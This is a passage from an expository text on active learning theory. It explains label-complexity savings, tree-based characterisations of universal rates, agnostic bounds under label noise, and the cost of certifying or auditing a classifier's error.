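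For classes of finite VC dimension the risk is much smaller, because a learner can keep a uniform guarantee while trying for a faster universal rate. It can give half its labels to a method with a good worst case and most of the rest to a method with a good universal rate, then compare the two classifiers on a few hundred labeled examples where they disagree. As in the aggregation procedure, the chosen classifier's error rate is at most about twice that of the better of the two. If the second method saves no labels, the learner has lost about half its labels and at most a factor of about two in error rate.

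## How large are the savings for different classes?

For any fixed target interval, an active learner's error rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of labels. For a general class of finite VC dimension, the guarantee is only o(1/ε) labels, which may be a much smaller saving. Balcan and colleagues showed in 2008 that exponential savings are impossible for some of these classes, and Hanneke and colleagues identified which in 2024.

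### A path down an infinite tree

In the 2008 example, the data points are the nodes of an infinite tree. Each classifier corresponds to one path down from the root and labels the nodes on that path positive and all others negative, so every level has exactly one positive node. The class has VC dimension 1 because no two nodes can take all four combinations of labels. If one node lies below the other, the lower one cannot be positive alone. Otherwise, they cannot both be positive.

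A learner that knows the positive node on one level still has to find out which of that node's children is positive. A negative label rules out only one child, so binary search doesn't work. To have a 95% chance of finding the positive child, the learner has to check about 95% of them.

The cost of this search in terms of ε depends on how many children there are and how likely each one is. Let ℓᵢ be the total probability of level i, and let cᵢ be the number of children of each node on that level. All nodes on a level are equally likely, so each node on level i has probability pᵢ = ℓᵢ/(c₀·c₁·…·cᵢ₋₁). Balcan and colleagues set

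cᵢ₋₁ = (c₀·c₁·…·cᵢ₋₂)/ℓᵢ.

Multiplying both sides by cᵢ₋₁ gives cᵢ₋₁² = 1/pᵢ, so the learner has to search among 1/√pᵢ siblings for a node of probability pᵢ. The level probabilities can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. The table uses 1/2 for the root, 1/4 for level 1, 1/8 for level 2 and so on.

| Level | Siblings to search | Nodes on the level | Probability of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
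| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 1/1,024 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 262,144 | 1/4,194,304 |
| 4 | 8,388,608 | 2.2 trillion | 1/70 trillion |

To get its error rate below 1/4,194,304, the learner must identify the positive node on level 3, which takes about 1,945 labels for a 95% chance. A passive learner would need about 12.6 million random labels to come across that node. Active learning still needs far fewer labels, but the number grows like 1/√ε, which eventually exceeds any power of log(1/ε).

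With intervals, the learner finds any given target once its budget is large enough, so the worst target has to change as the budget grows. In the tree, the learner can keep failing on the same target as the budget grows. Suppose the path is chosen at random, one child at a time. At every level, a learner with too few labels has at least some fixed chance of missing the positive node. So there must be one path on which it fails at infinitely many levels.

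The same construction can force the number of labels arbitrarily close to 1/ε. Take any function φ that is o(1/ε), and give each node φ(p) children of probability p. The children of one node have total probability p·φ(p), which tends to zero as p shrinks. A small enough p therefore keeps the total probability of all the children in a level within that level's share, regardless of how many parents they have. The learner then needs on the order of φ(ε) labels at infinitely many error rates, so o(1/ε) is the best guarantee that covers every class of finite VC dimension.

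For example, let φ(ε) be 1/(ε·log₂(1/ε)), with the same level probabilities as before. Level 1 still has four nodes. On level 2, each node has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the learner has to search among 134 million siblings. On level 3, each node's probability has about 2.6 billion zeros after the decimal point. No one would ever need to search that level, so the example limits what can be proved in general more than what happens in practice.

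Balcan and colleagues call such problems "somewhat contrived", but with a suitable distribution the same structure can occur in familiar classes, such as linear separators in the plane and rectangles. Combining classes can also create it. Intersecting a classifier from one class with a classifier from another gives a classifier that is positive only where both are positive. The class of these intersections may not allow exponential savings even when both original classes do.

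### Four possible rates

Balcan and colleagues left open which conditions are necessary and sufficient for exponential savings. Hanneke and colleagues answered the question for learners that must handle every data distribution. They assume error-free labels and use universal rates, whose constants may depend on the target and distribution. They prove that every class has one of four best rates for the expected error after n labels:

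- arbitrarily fast, meaning that some learner achieves any rate chosen in advance, such as e^(−n²)
- e^(−n), which corresponds to a number of labels of order log(1/ε)
- o(1/n), but with no better rate that covers the whole class
- arbitrarily slow, meaning that the error tends to zero on each problem but no rate covers them all.

The rate depends on whether the class contains certain infinite trees. Each node holds one or more examples, and each branch below it labels them. For any finite path from the top, some classifier in the class must fit all the labels along it.

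| Tree | Top node | Second level | Third level | What a branch does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littlestone tree | 1 example, 2 branches | 1 example, 2 branches | 1 example, 2 branches | Gives the example one of its two labels |
| Star tree | 1 example, 1 branch | 2 examples, 2 branches | 3 examples, 3 branches | Flips the label of one example and keeps the rest |
| VCL tree | 1 example, 2 branches | 2 examples, 4 branches | 3 examples, 8 branches | Gives the examples one of their possible labellings |

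A class with no infinite Littlestone tree can be learned arbitrarily fast. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite star tree has rate e^(−n). If a class has an infinite star tree but no infinite VCL tree, its rate is o(1/n), and if it has an infinite VCL tree, its rate is arbitrarily slow.

### Littlestone trees and searches that end

A Littlestone tree is like a plan for a binary search in which either answer is possible at every step. For thresholds on the line, the top node could be the example 1/2. The next example is 1/4 if 1/2 is positive and 3/4 if it is negative. There is always another number between the last negative and the last positive, so the tree never ends.

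For thresholds on the positive integers, such a tree can be as deep as desired, but never infinitely deep. If the top example is 100 and it is positive, only the thresholds from 1 to 100 remain, and these allow at most six more full levels. If the top example is a million, a positive label allows at most 19 more.

Because of this difference, a learner that has found an integer labeled positive can find the exact threshold with a finite number of labels. On the line, each label only narrows the interval that contains the threshold.

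*Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that no learner can achieve an error rate faster than e^(−n) for a class with an infinite Littlestone tree, even if it knows the data distribution and can ask any yes/no question. A counting argument shows why. Suppose every node of the tree has some probability, which falls by a factor of four from each level to the next, and a random path determines the target. After n yes/no answers, the learner can return at most 2ⁿ different classifiers. But the first n + 1 turns of the path can go 2ⁿ⁺¹ ways, and each classifier gets every turn right for only one of them. So with probability at least one half, the learner misclassifies a node whose probability is at least of order 4^(−n).

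If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the algorithm can reach any chosen rate using only label requests. It uses an online learner from *A Theory of Universal Learning*. This learner predicts labels one at a time and makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that fits the class.

1. Split a sample of unlabelled examples into batches. For each batch, try every possible labelling of its first few examples, then of longer initial stretches, and train a copy of the online learner on each labelling.
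2. Draw a second, much larger unlabelled sample, and merge any classifiers that agree on all of it.
3. Rank the remaining classifiers. A classifier ranks highly if at least a third of the batches produce it from a short initial stretch.
4. For each pair among the top √n classifiers, request the label of one example on which they differ. Return a classifier that gets all these labels right.

Training uses no labels, because one of the guessed labellings in each batch must be correct. For any fixed problem, most batches produce the correct classifier from an initial stretch of some fixed length. The rank of that classifier is therefore bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on n, so it is among the top √n once n is large enough.

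To achieve a target rate R(n), the second sample must contain more than 1/R(n) examples. With ten labels, a rate of e^(−n²) would require over 10⁴³ unlabelled examples. "Arbitrarily fast" therefore means that labels no longer limit accuracy, although the supply of unlabelled examples still does. A learner that knows the distribution doesn't need this sample, and its error rate reaches exactly zero after a finite number of labels.

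More complicated classes can also have no infinite Littlestone tree. One example is the class of rules that flag a record when a weighted sum of its counts reaches some limit, with every weight positive. If one record is positive, any record with counts at least as high in every column is positive too. So if the learner has not already inferred that a record is positive, that record must have a lower count in at least one column when compared with each earlier positive. Because the counts are whole numbers, this can happen only finitely many times, so the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

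A class with infinite VC dimension can still be learned arbitrarily fast. For instance, the class whose examples come in groups of size one, two, three and so on has no infinite Littlestone tree, because a single positive label leaves only finitely many possible labelings.

### Star trees and one flipped label

A star tree turns the star number into a sequence of searches. A node with k examples has k branches, and each branch flips the label of a different example. The learner has to find which label was flipped, then repeat the search at a larger node. The 2008 tree contains such a sequence, because the children of a node can serve as the examples and exactly one of them is positive.

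Hanneke and colleagues use this to show why a class with an infinite star tree cannot do better than o(1/n). They take a random path and spread a total probability of q evenly over the k examples of one of its nodes, where k is at least eight times the label budget n. The learner then has at least a 7/8 chance of not requesting the flipped label. If it doesn't request that label, it cannot tell which of the remaining examples has it, and with probability at least 6/7 it gets at least one of them wrong. That mistake adds q/k to the error rate, or about q/(8n) when k is about 8n.

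If q could stay the same, the error rate would be of order 1/n. But a single distribution has to cover infinitely many nodes, so their probabilities must shrink towards zero, which makes the rate slightly better than 1/n. In the proof, skipping down the path to nodes with enough examples can still force the rate above any given o(1/n) function.

Intervals have stars of every size but no infinite star tree. The second level of a star tree has two examples, and whatever labels they start with, at least one of the two branches contains a positive example. Once the learner has a positive example, it only has to locate the interval's two endpoints. That amounts to two threshold problems with a combined star number of 4, so no node further down that branch can have five examples.

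The same reasoning leads to an algorithm with rate e^(−n). The learner uses half its labels on random examples to find a restriction on the possible labels that leaves a finite star number s. For intervals, finding a positive example is enough. The learner uses the other half to work out the labels of a sample whose size grows exponentially with n, which is possible because labelling m examples takes only on the order of s·log m requests. It then trains a passive learner on this sample. The number of labels needed to find the restriction and the resulting value of s depend on the problem.

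Linear separators in two or more dimensions have an infinite star tree. In the plane, the construction starts with a line that fits the labels assigned so far and places k new examples along it, on an arc so flat that it hardly bends away from the line. A slightly tilted or shifted line separates each new example from the others. Since this line is very close to the original, it still fits all the earlier labels. The next node uses k + 1 examples on an even flatter arc along the new line, and the process can continue forever.

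### VCL trees and labels that reveal nothing

VCL stands for Vapnik–Chervonenkis–Littlestone. A node with k examples has a branch for each of their 2ᵏ labellings, so the class must shatter larger and larger sets while still fitting all the labels higher up the path. If the VC dimension is d, no node can have d + 1 examples, so a class of finite VC dimension never has an infinite VCL tree. The class of all classifiers on an infinite set has one, because each node can use new examples.

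In a VCL node, each example's label can be positive or negative regardless of the others, whereas in a star all but one of the examples keep their expected labels. Suppose the k examples in a VCL node have a total probability of q, their labels are random, and the learner requests half of them. It has to guess the other half and gets about half of those wrong, so its error rate is about q/4. In a star, a single mistake would add only q/k to the error rate.

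Because q/4 does not depend on k, a large enough node can keep the error rate at q/4 for as many labels as desired. The probabilities of successive nodes must fall, but they can fall arbitrarily slowly relative to the number of labels each node uses up.

### Comparison with passive learning

*A Theory of Universal Learning* had already used Littlestone and VCL trees to classify the rates of passive learning. Every class has one of three possible rates, except trivial classes with one or two classifiers.

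| Class | Infinite trees | Passive rate | Active rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the positive integers | None | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily fast |
| Thresholds on the line | Littlestone | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Intervals on the line | Littlestone | 1/n | e^(−n) |
| Linear separators in two or more dimensions | Littlestone and star | 1/n | o(1/n), but no better in general |
| All classifiers on an infinite set | Littlestone, star and VCL | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

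For thresholds on the integers, a passive learner makes no errors once it has seen the nearest integers that occur in the data on either side of the point where the label changes. Each has a fixed probability, so the chance of missing one falls exponentially with the number of examples. An active learner can search for these integers and infer the labels of all the other examples.

On the line, the rates for thresholds and intervals are those of random labelling and binary search.

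Linear separators have the same passive rate as thresholds and intervals, but a much smaller guaranteed saving. The passive rates match because the learner relies on labels for random examples in every case. A difference appears only when the learner can choose which labels to request, because in some classes even a chosen label may not rule out many candidates at once.

This difference disappears when the learner can ask arbitrary yes/no questions. Hanneke and colleagues show that every class with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, including linear separators, then has a rate of e^(−n). For example, if exactly one of 1,000 labels is flipped, the learner could ask whether it is among the first 500. Ten such questions identify it, whereas requesting labels one at a time might take 999 requests.

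Balcan and colleagues concluded that active learning "essentially always helps" in the long run. The later classification identifies the exact exceptions when labels are error-free. Classes with an infinite VCL tree allow no general improvement in rate, because both active and passive learners may be arbitrarily slow. A class with only one classifier, or only a classifier and its exact opposite, also leaves nothing to improve, because one label is enough.

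The theorem of Balcan and colleagues also excludes individual targets that a passive learner can identify exactly, with probability 1 − δ, from a finite number of labels. For fixed δ, every threshold on the integers is such a target. The rate table still shows an improvement for these thresholds because it uses expected error, which includes the small chance that a passive learner never sees an example it needs to identify the threshold.

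Classes with an infinite VCL tree are still an exception when labels can be wrong, because that setting includes error-free labels as a special case. The other passive rates become slower. Hanneke shows in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that the best passive rate for linear separators becomes o(n^(−1/2)) instead of 1/n.

### Linear separators on a sphere and elsewhere

Balcan and colleagues proved exponential savings for linear separators when the data is spread evenly over a sphere. The classification gives linear separators a weaker guarantee because it requires one rate that holds under every distribution. A few unfavourable distributions are enough to rule out e^(−n), even if the learner does much better on ordinary data.

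The disagreement coefficient θ shows why the sphere is favourable. Suppose k other classifiers each differ from the target on a separate region of probability r. The region of disagreement at radius r then has probability at least k·r, so k is at most θ. On the sphere, θ is finite for every separator that gives both labels to some of the data, so the number of such classifiers cannot keep growing as the learner gets closer to the target. It can keep growing when the distribution is concentrated on the flat arcs of a star tree.

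Balcan and colleagues prove that if a class allows exponential savings under each of two distributions, it also allows them under any mixture of the two. The learner sorts the unlabelled examples into two streams that look like draws from the two distributions, learns from each separately, and finds a classifier close to both results. This takes at most twice as many labels as learning under the harder distribution alone, with ε/3 and δ/2 in place of ε and δ. Repeating the procedure extends the result to mixtures of any finite number of such distributions.

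The classification therefore depends on behaviour at infinitely many scales, which real data never have. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so only finitely many examples are possible and every class can be learned arbitrarily fast. But this doesn't guarantee a saving with an ordinary number of labels. Suppose half of the data are spread evenly over a million points on a circle, and the target line cuts off one of them. Getting the error rate below one in two million would take hundreds of thousands of labels, because the learner has to find that point.

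In practice, the data distribution may therefore matter more than the class's place in the table. A modest θ is a better reason to expect savings than a rate of e^(−n), because the error may start to fall exponentially only after a very long search.

### The supply of unlabelled examples

Hanneke and colleagues assume that a learner with n labels sees u(n) unlabelled examples. The learner must fix u(n) before it starts, but u(n) has no upper limit, and the learner can still choose each label request based on earlier answers. The researchers note that known active learning algorithms either work this way already or can do so with almost no loss.

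The o(1/n) algorithm needs a number of unlabelled examples that grows like a power of n, while the e^(−n) algorithm needs exponentially many. For example, 30 labels are enough to locate a threshold to within one part in a billion, but the pool must contain about a billion examples to provide points that close together.

The proof that star trees prevent exponential savings relies on u(n) being fixed in advance. The examples further down the path depend on which labels were flipped higher up, so they could reveal the target even without labels. To prevent this, the proof makes these examples so rare that a learner drawing u(n) examples has at least a 90% chance of seeing none of them. This step would fail if the learner could keep drawing until it found one.

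For the same reason, the classification might change if the learner knew the data distribution. Hanneke and colleagues leave this question open. The 2008 tree shows that knowing the distribution does not always help, because its distribution is the same for every target and all nodes off the path are negative. In a general star tree, examples off the path can have other labels, and these labels might reveal the path.

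## Does the gap remain when labels are noisy?

The label savings described so far depend on correct labels and on a class that contains a perfect classifier. Without these assumptions, a learner can still be accurate but unable to prove it. Proving that its classifier is nearly as good as any in the class is now different from proving how often the classifier is wrong. Well-chosen labels can be enough for the first, but usually not for the second.

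### Aiming for the best available classifier

Let β be the lowest error rate of any classifier in the class. In the agnostic case, β can be above zero, and the learner aims for an error rate of at most β + ε. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds β.

When labels are noisy, even the best classifier in the class gets some of them wrong, so a learner that discards a candidate after one mistake, as CAL does, may discard the best one. The learner has to compare error counts instead and drop a candidate only when another is clearly better. Hanneke credits the first real progress on this problem to A² ("agnostic active"), an algorithm that Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford published in 2006.

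Suppose two candidates remain, and they differ on 10% of examples. As in the aggregation procedure, only labels from those examples help the learner choose. If the better candidate is right on 55% of those examples, the error rates differ by 0.01. An active learner then needs about 270 labels for a 95% chance of picking the better candidate. A passive learner needs about 2,700, because the candidates agree on nine out of ten randomly drawn examples.

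In general, if two candidate classifiers disagree on an example with probability p and their error rates differ by ε, the active learner needs on the order of p²/ε² labels and the passive learner p/ε². Two classifiers with error rates near β can disagree on at most about 2β of examples, since one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. The active learner therefore needs at most on the order of β²/ε² labels and the passive learner β/ε², so choosing which examples to label reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/β.

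### Nearly fair coins

In the worst case, no active learner can do better than this. Kääriäinen (2006) proved in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* that for any class there are distributions with best error β on which every active learner needs on the order of β²/ε² labels. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (2021) describes the idea as estimating the bias of a nearly fair coin. Choosing which flip to look at doesn't help, because every flip is equally uninformative.

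Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, raised the lower bound to order dβ²/ε², where d is the VC dimension. Their proof uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. With d = 10, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the construction looks like this:

- One point has probability 86% and is always positive.
- The other nine points have a probability of about 1.6% each. Each has a usual label, which the expert gives 64% of the time.
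- The best classifier gives every point its usual label. It is wrong on 36% of the labels at the nine points, which makes its error rate 5%.
- Each wrong guess about a usual label adds about 0.0044 to the error rate, so a learner that gets three of them wrong misses its target.

The labels at one point give no information about the others, so the learner has to test nine separate coins. The number of flips needed to find which way a coin is biased grows like 1/γ², where γ is the distance between its probability of heads and one half. Here γ is 1/7, which gives 49 labels per coin and 441 in total, before constants. In general γ is of order ε/β, so the total is of order dβ²/ε². A passive learner has to test the same coins, but 86% of its labels go to the point whose label is already obvious, so the corresponding bound is of order dβ/ε².

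The proof's constant is 1/125, so in this example it guarantees only that the learner needs about four labels. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of labels grows. If β stays fixed while ε becomes ten times smaller, active and passive learning both need a hundred times as many labels, so no guarantee that covers every distribution can promise exponential savings. Active learning still needs fewer labels than passive learning, by a factor of about 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%.

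Hanneke and Yang show that at high noise levels, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of active labels in the worst case. For intervals, requiring a minimum width greatly reduces the number of labels needed when labels are error-free, but has much less effect when β is large compared with ε.

### Noise that stays away from one half

Label noise does less damage when fewer labels are wrong. Under bounded noise, each label is wrong with a probability below some limit less than one half, and the best classifier in the class predicts the more likely label everywhere. According to *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011), which cites Kääriäinen, bounded noise changes the number of labels active learning needs only by constant and logarithmic factors.

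For example, suppose a learner uses binary search to find a threshold, and each label is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. At each step, the learner can request the labels of seven neighbouring examples and follow the majority, which is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. Seven steps then take 49 labels, instead of the 7 needed without noise, and the search fails less than 2% of the time. Fourteen steps take 98 labels, locate the threshold to within 0.0001, and fail less than 4% of the time. The lower bound for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001 is on the order of a million labels, but it doesn't apply here because it comes from distributions with nearly random labels, which bounded noise at 10% rules out.

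The search still certifies its excess error, as long as the noise limit is correct. If 45% of the labels near the middle of the line were wrong, a majority vote of seven labels would be wrong 39% of the time, and the certificate would often be false.

Bounded noise hurts methods that ask the expert richer questions more than it hurts methods that only request single labels. *Robust Interactive Learning* finds that richer questions have enormous benefits when labels are error-free, but only modest benefits under bounded noise, even though this kind of noise is mild.

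Hanneke also extended *Activized Learning* to noisy labels and found that, under broad classes of noise, active learning typically improves on the known results for passive learning.

### Removing the disagreement coefficient

The lower bound left open whether every class could save a factor of β. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, quote the best general upper bound of earlier work as

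dθ·(log(1/ε) + β²/ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where θ is the disagreement coefficient.

With noisy labels, only radii of about β or more matter for the second term, so θ can be as large as 1/β. The term then becomes dβ/ε², the same as for passive learning. This happens for intervals when the best classifier is all-negative, so the earlier bounds guaranteed no saving in the case that was already the hardest to certify.

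In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke removed θ from the leading term. For every concept class, that term is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to β, and it matches the lower bound of order dβ²/ε². *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) determines the number of random labels passive learning needs, up to constants for every fixed β, so the saving doesn't come from overestimating that number.

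The table gives the leading terms for d = 10, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, without constants or logarithms.

| Learner and bound | Leading term |
|---|---|
| Passive | 5,000 |
| Active, earlier bound, θ = 20 | 5,000 |
| Active, earlier bound, θ = 2 | 500 |
| Active, 2025 bound | 250 |

The leading term vanishes when β is zero, but some problems require on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels even when the labels are error-free, where s is the star number. A complete bound therefore needs another term at least that large. For intervals with β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this other term is at least of order 100, while the leading term is only 50. The leading term exceeds 1/ε only when ε is below dβ², which is 0.005 here. If β is smaller than ε, the worst case for intervals is close to the error-free one, where active learning guarantees no reduction in the order of magnitude of the number of labels.

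To remove θ, the algorithm has to handle many near-best candidates that differ in different places. Comparing two of them takes few labels if the learner requests labels only where they differ. But the places where some pair differs can together cover most of the data.

In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) describe the 2025 strategy as adaptively isolating regions of high variance while pruning the concept class. They use a similar strategy for passive learning under Tsybakov noise, where labels can be arbitrarily close to random as long as such examples are rare.

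1. Estimate error rates on the current region, which at first contains all examples, and keep only the candidates close to the best.
2. Look for two remaining candidates that have nearly equal error rates but differ on many examples. Move the examples on which they differ into a separate region.
3. Repeat step 2 until no such pair remains. Each move adds at least a minimum amount of probability to the separate region, so the process must end.
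4. Apply the same steps to the separate region with new limits. After the last round, return a classifier that does well enough in every region.

Two candidates can disagree often and still have similar error rates only if each is right about half the time where they disagree. Step 2 therefore collects the places where labels do little to separate good candidates. Elsewhere, the remaining candidates are either close together or easy to tell apart.

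This separation is especially useful to an active learner, which can concentrate its label requests on a small region. If the noisy region has probability of order β, comparing candidates inside it takes on the order of dβ²/ε² labels, by the same arithmetic as for two candidates. That term no longer depends on the probability of the full region of disagreement, which θ measures.

### Certifying the excess error

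A learner can certify a small excess error without knowing β. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an algorithm that, when loss is measured by counting errors, requests a label whenever two remaining candidates disagree. It drops a candidate only if its error rate on the examples so far exceeds the lowest by more than a margin Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best classifier is never dropped, and the returned classifier has excess error at most 2Δ. The margin depends only on the number of examples processed, the number of candidates and δ, so the learner can always calculate the bound.

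The bound is very conservative. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, the learner must process about 14.7 million examples to certify an excess error of 0.01, although it requests labels for only some of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are often loose. They used a smaller margin when they trained a version of the algorithm to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. This version performed about as well as a learner with all 2,000 labels while requesting fewer than a third of them, but the formal certificate does not hold with the smaller margin.

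Hanneke's 2025 result is a worst-case guarantee, so it can also provide a certificate in advance, as in the error-free case. Here, this requires knowing an upper limit on β as well as the constants in the bound.

For a single fixed problem, label noise can widen the gap between being accurate and certifying it. If the labels are fair coin flips on the 10% of examples where the two candidates differ, the candidates are tied, and the learner can return either one with zero excess error before requesting any labels. But to certify that its choice is within ε of the best, it needs enough labels to rule out an advantage larger than ε for the other candidate.

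| Excess error aimed at (ε) | Labels to be accurate | Labels to certify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | about 270 |
| 0.001 | 0 | about 27,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | about 2.7 million |

The cost of the certificate grows like 1/ε² here, compared with 1/ε for an interval with no positives and error-free labels.

### Excess error is not total error

A certificate for the excess error does not bound the total error rate. Suppose the two tied candidates are both wrong on some of the examples where they agree. Each candidate's total error rate is 7% if these shared mistakes make up 2% of all examples, and 35% if they make up 30%. The 270 labels come only from the region where the candidates differ, so they look the same in both cases. The learner can therefore correctly certify that its choice's error rate is within 0.01 of the best candidate's without knowing whether the best candidate has a low error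 rate.

In the realizable case, β is zero by assumption, so excess error equals total error. With noisy labels, the learner also has to find β, which requires labels from the places where all its candidates agree.

The next table compares the leading terms for learning, omitting constants, to the number of random labels needed to measure the total error rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Every row uses d = 10 and ε = 0.01.

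| Best error in the class (β) | Passive learning | Active learning | Measuring total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 | about 750 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 250 | about 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 20,000 | 4,000 | about 6,100 |

The learning columns omit constants, so the table compares only orders of magnitude. It does not show that a learner could train with 250 labels and then use seven times as many for measurement.

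Measurement is likely to need more labels than active learning when dβ is well below 1. Measurement takes on the order of β/ε² labels, whatever the VC dimension d, while active learning takes on the order of dβ²/ε². With a VC dimension of 1,000 and β = 0.05, active learning would need 25,000 labels, ignoring constant factors, and measurement would still take about 1,800. In passive learning, measurement needs at most the same order of labels as learning, since d is at least 1.

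An active learner can reuse its training labels to estimate total error if every example had some chance of being labelled. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives an algorithm whose weighted sample provides unbiased error estimates, even for classifiers outside the learner's own class. To correct for the learner's choice of which examples to label, the algorithm weights each labelled example by the inverse of its chance of being labelled, so an example that had a 1% chance counts as 100 examples. An estimate that depends on a few such examples can be far from the true error even though it is unbiased.

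### Learning for several groups at once

Sometimes a learner needs the total error rate even to choose between candidate classifiers. Zhang and Zhou study a learner that faces k data distributions, such as patients at k hospitals, and wants a classifier whose error rate on the worst of them is as low as possible. With one distribution, the mistakes that two candidates share cancel out when the learner compares them, but they do not cancel when it compares worst-case error rates, because the shared mistakes may be more common in one distribution than in another.

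Zhang and Zhou illustrate this with two candidates and two groups. In one version, the first candidate makes no errors in group 1, and the second has an error rate of 20%. In group 2, the candidates differ on 10% of examples, and the second candidate is right on all of them. They agree on the other 90% of group 2, and the better choice depends on how often they are both wrong there.

| Shared mistakes, as a share of group 2 | First candidate's worst error | Second candidate's worst error | Better choice |
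|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 20% | First |
| 15% | 25% | 20% | Second |

The labels are the same in both rows wherever the candidates differ, so the learner can choose correctly only if it also requests labels where the candidates agree.

Zhang and Zhou prove that this can require on the order of kβ/ε² labels, where β is now the lowest worst-group error rate that any classifier in the class achieves. The result holds when β is at least 8ε, for classes that contain two classifiers with enough points of agreement and disagreement. With five groups (k = 5), β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 5,000 labels, or 1,000 per group, ignoring constant factors. Measuring the error rate in each group separately takes the same order of labels.

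The lower bound applies to proper learners, which must return a classifier from the class. The two groups in the example don't overlap, so an improper learner could use the first candidate's answers in group 1 and the second's in group 2. That would be the best combination of the two candidates, whatever mistakes they share. Zhang and Zhou still conjecture that a similar lower bound holds for improper learners in general.

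Their algorithm for small ε has two stages and needs β as an input. It first narrows the class to candidates that differ from the best by an amount of order β in every group. It then labels a random sample from the part of each group where these candidates agree, and reuses that sample whenever it needs to account for shared mistakes. New labels after that come only from places where the candidates disagree. Up to logarithmic factors, the total is of order

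kβ/ε² + θ·(d + k)·(β + ε)²/ε²,

where θ is the largest disagreement coefficient in any group. The second term depends on the sum of d and k, whereas an earlier bound by Rittler and Chaudhuri depended on their product.

If ε is at least 100β, shared mistakes are too rare to change the choice, and the learner can again skip the examples on which its candidates agree. For smaller ε, it requests labels on those examples and uses them to estimate the rate of shared mistakes in each group to a precision of order ε. Combining these labels with those from the region of disagreement, it can approximate its total error rate in every group.

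## What does it cost to check a finished classifier?

When a learner cannot certify its own classifier, someone else has to check it, usually with an audit sample. An auditor draws fresh examples at random, asks the expert to label them, and counts how often the classifier disagrees with those labels, so the expert's mistakes affect the result. An audit needs no assumption about the concept class, not even that it contains a perfect classifier.

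### The price of a random audit

An audit needs the fewest labels when it finds no errors. It then needs as many as a passive learner does to find a threshold, because (1 − ε)^n again has to fall to 5%. That happens when n is about 3/ε, so 299 labels that reveal no errors rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence, and 2,995 rule out one above 0.1%.

To pass reliably, a classifier's error rate must be well below the limit. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 299 labeled examples. For a 95% chance of passing, its error rate must be below about 0.02%. The auditor can allow one error if she collects 473 labels, two if she collects 628, and three if she collects 773, but she must fix the allowance in advance. If she starts with 299 labels and extends the audit to 473 only when she finds exactly one error, a classifier with a 1% error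 rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

An auditor may want an estimate instead of a pass or fail. If the true error rate is e, the share of errors among n random labels has variance e(1 − e)/n. A margin of ±m at 95% confidence therefore takes about

n = 3.84·e(1 − e)/m²

labels. For a fixed margin, this number falls as the classifier improves, but a margin of one percentage point says little about an error rate of 1%. Measuring an error rate to within a fifth of its own value takes about 9,500 labels at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%, so the cost again grows like 1/e.

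### Why training labels give a biased estimate

Reusing the training labels would avoid the need to label more examples for an audit, but an active learner doesn't choose its training examples at random. Suppose a pool has 1,000 examples. A classifier is wrong on 20 of the 100 examples near its boundary and on 9 of the other 900, so its error rate is 2.9%. If 80 of the learner's 100 labels are near the boundary, the classifier is wrong on about 16% of the labelled examples, more than five times its true error rate.

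Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that this bias is stronger for overconfident models, so it can also distort comparisons between models. The bias can reverse if the learner fits its classifier to the same labels. For example, an interval learner that has missed a second interval still makes no errors on its training examples.

The inverse-probability weights used with noisy labels remove this selection bias. Here the selection probability is 80% near the boundary and 1 in 45 elsewhere, so an error near the boundary counts as 1.25 errors and any other error counts as 45. On average, the sample contains 16 errors near the boundary, which count as 20, and 0.2 errors elsewhere, which count as 9. The total is 29 in 1,000, which is correct.

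More generally, let ℓᵢ be 1 if the classifier is wrong on example i and 0 if it is right. With selection probability pᵢ, the example contributes ℓᵢ/pᵢ when the auditor selects it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is ℓᵢ. If the auditor selects examples independently from a pool of N, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²)·Σ ℓᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

In the example, 82% of samples contain none of the nine errors away from the boundary. When a sample contains one, that error adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimate. The weighted estimate is unbiased but less precise than an ordinary audit, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 1.6 for 100 random labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove a general bound on the deviation of such estimates, and this bound doubles whenever the smallest selection probability halves.

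### The best selection probabilities

Labels chosen for training are a poor choice for an audit, but other choices can beat random sampling. Kossen and colleagues call this active testing. To find the best probabilities, suppose the auditor draws one example at a time, picks example i with probability qᵢ, and averages the values ℓᵢ/(N·qᵢ). The variance of one draw is

(1/N²)·Σ ℓᵢ²/qᵢ − e².

This is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ. Every draw would then give exactly e, but the auditor would already have to know where the errors are.

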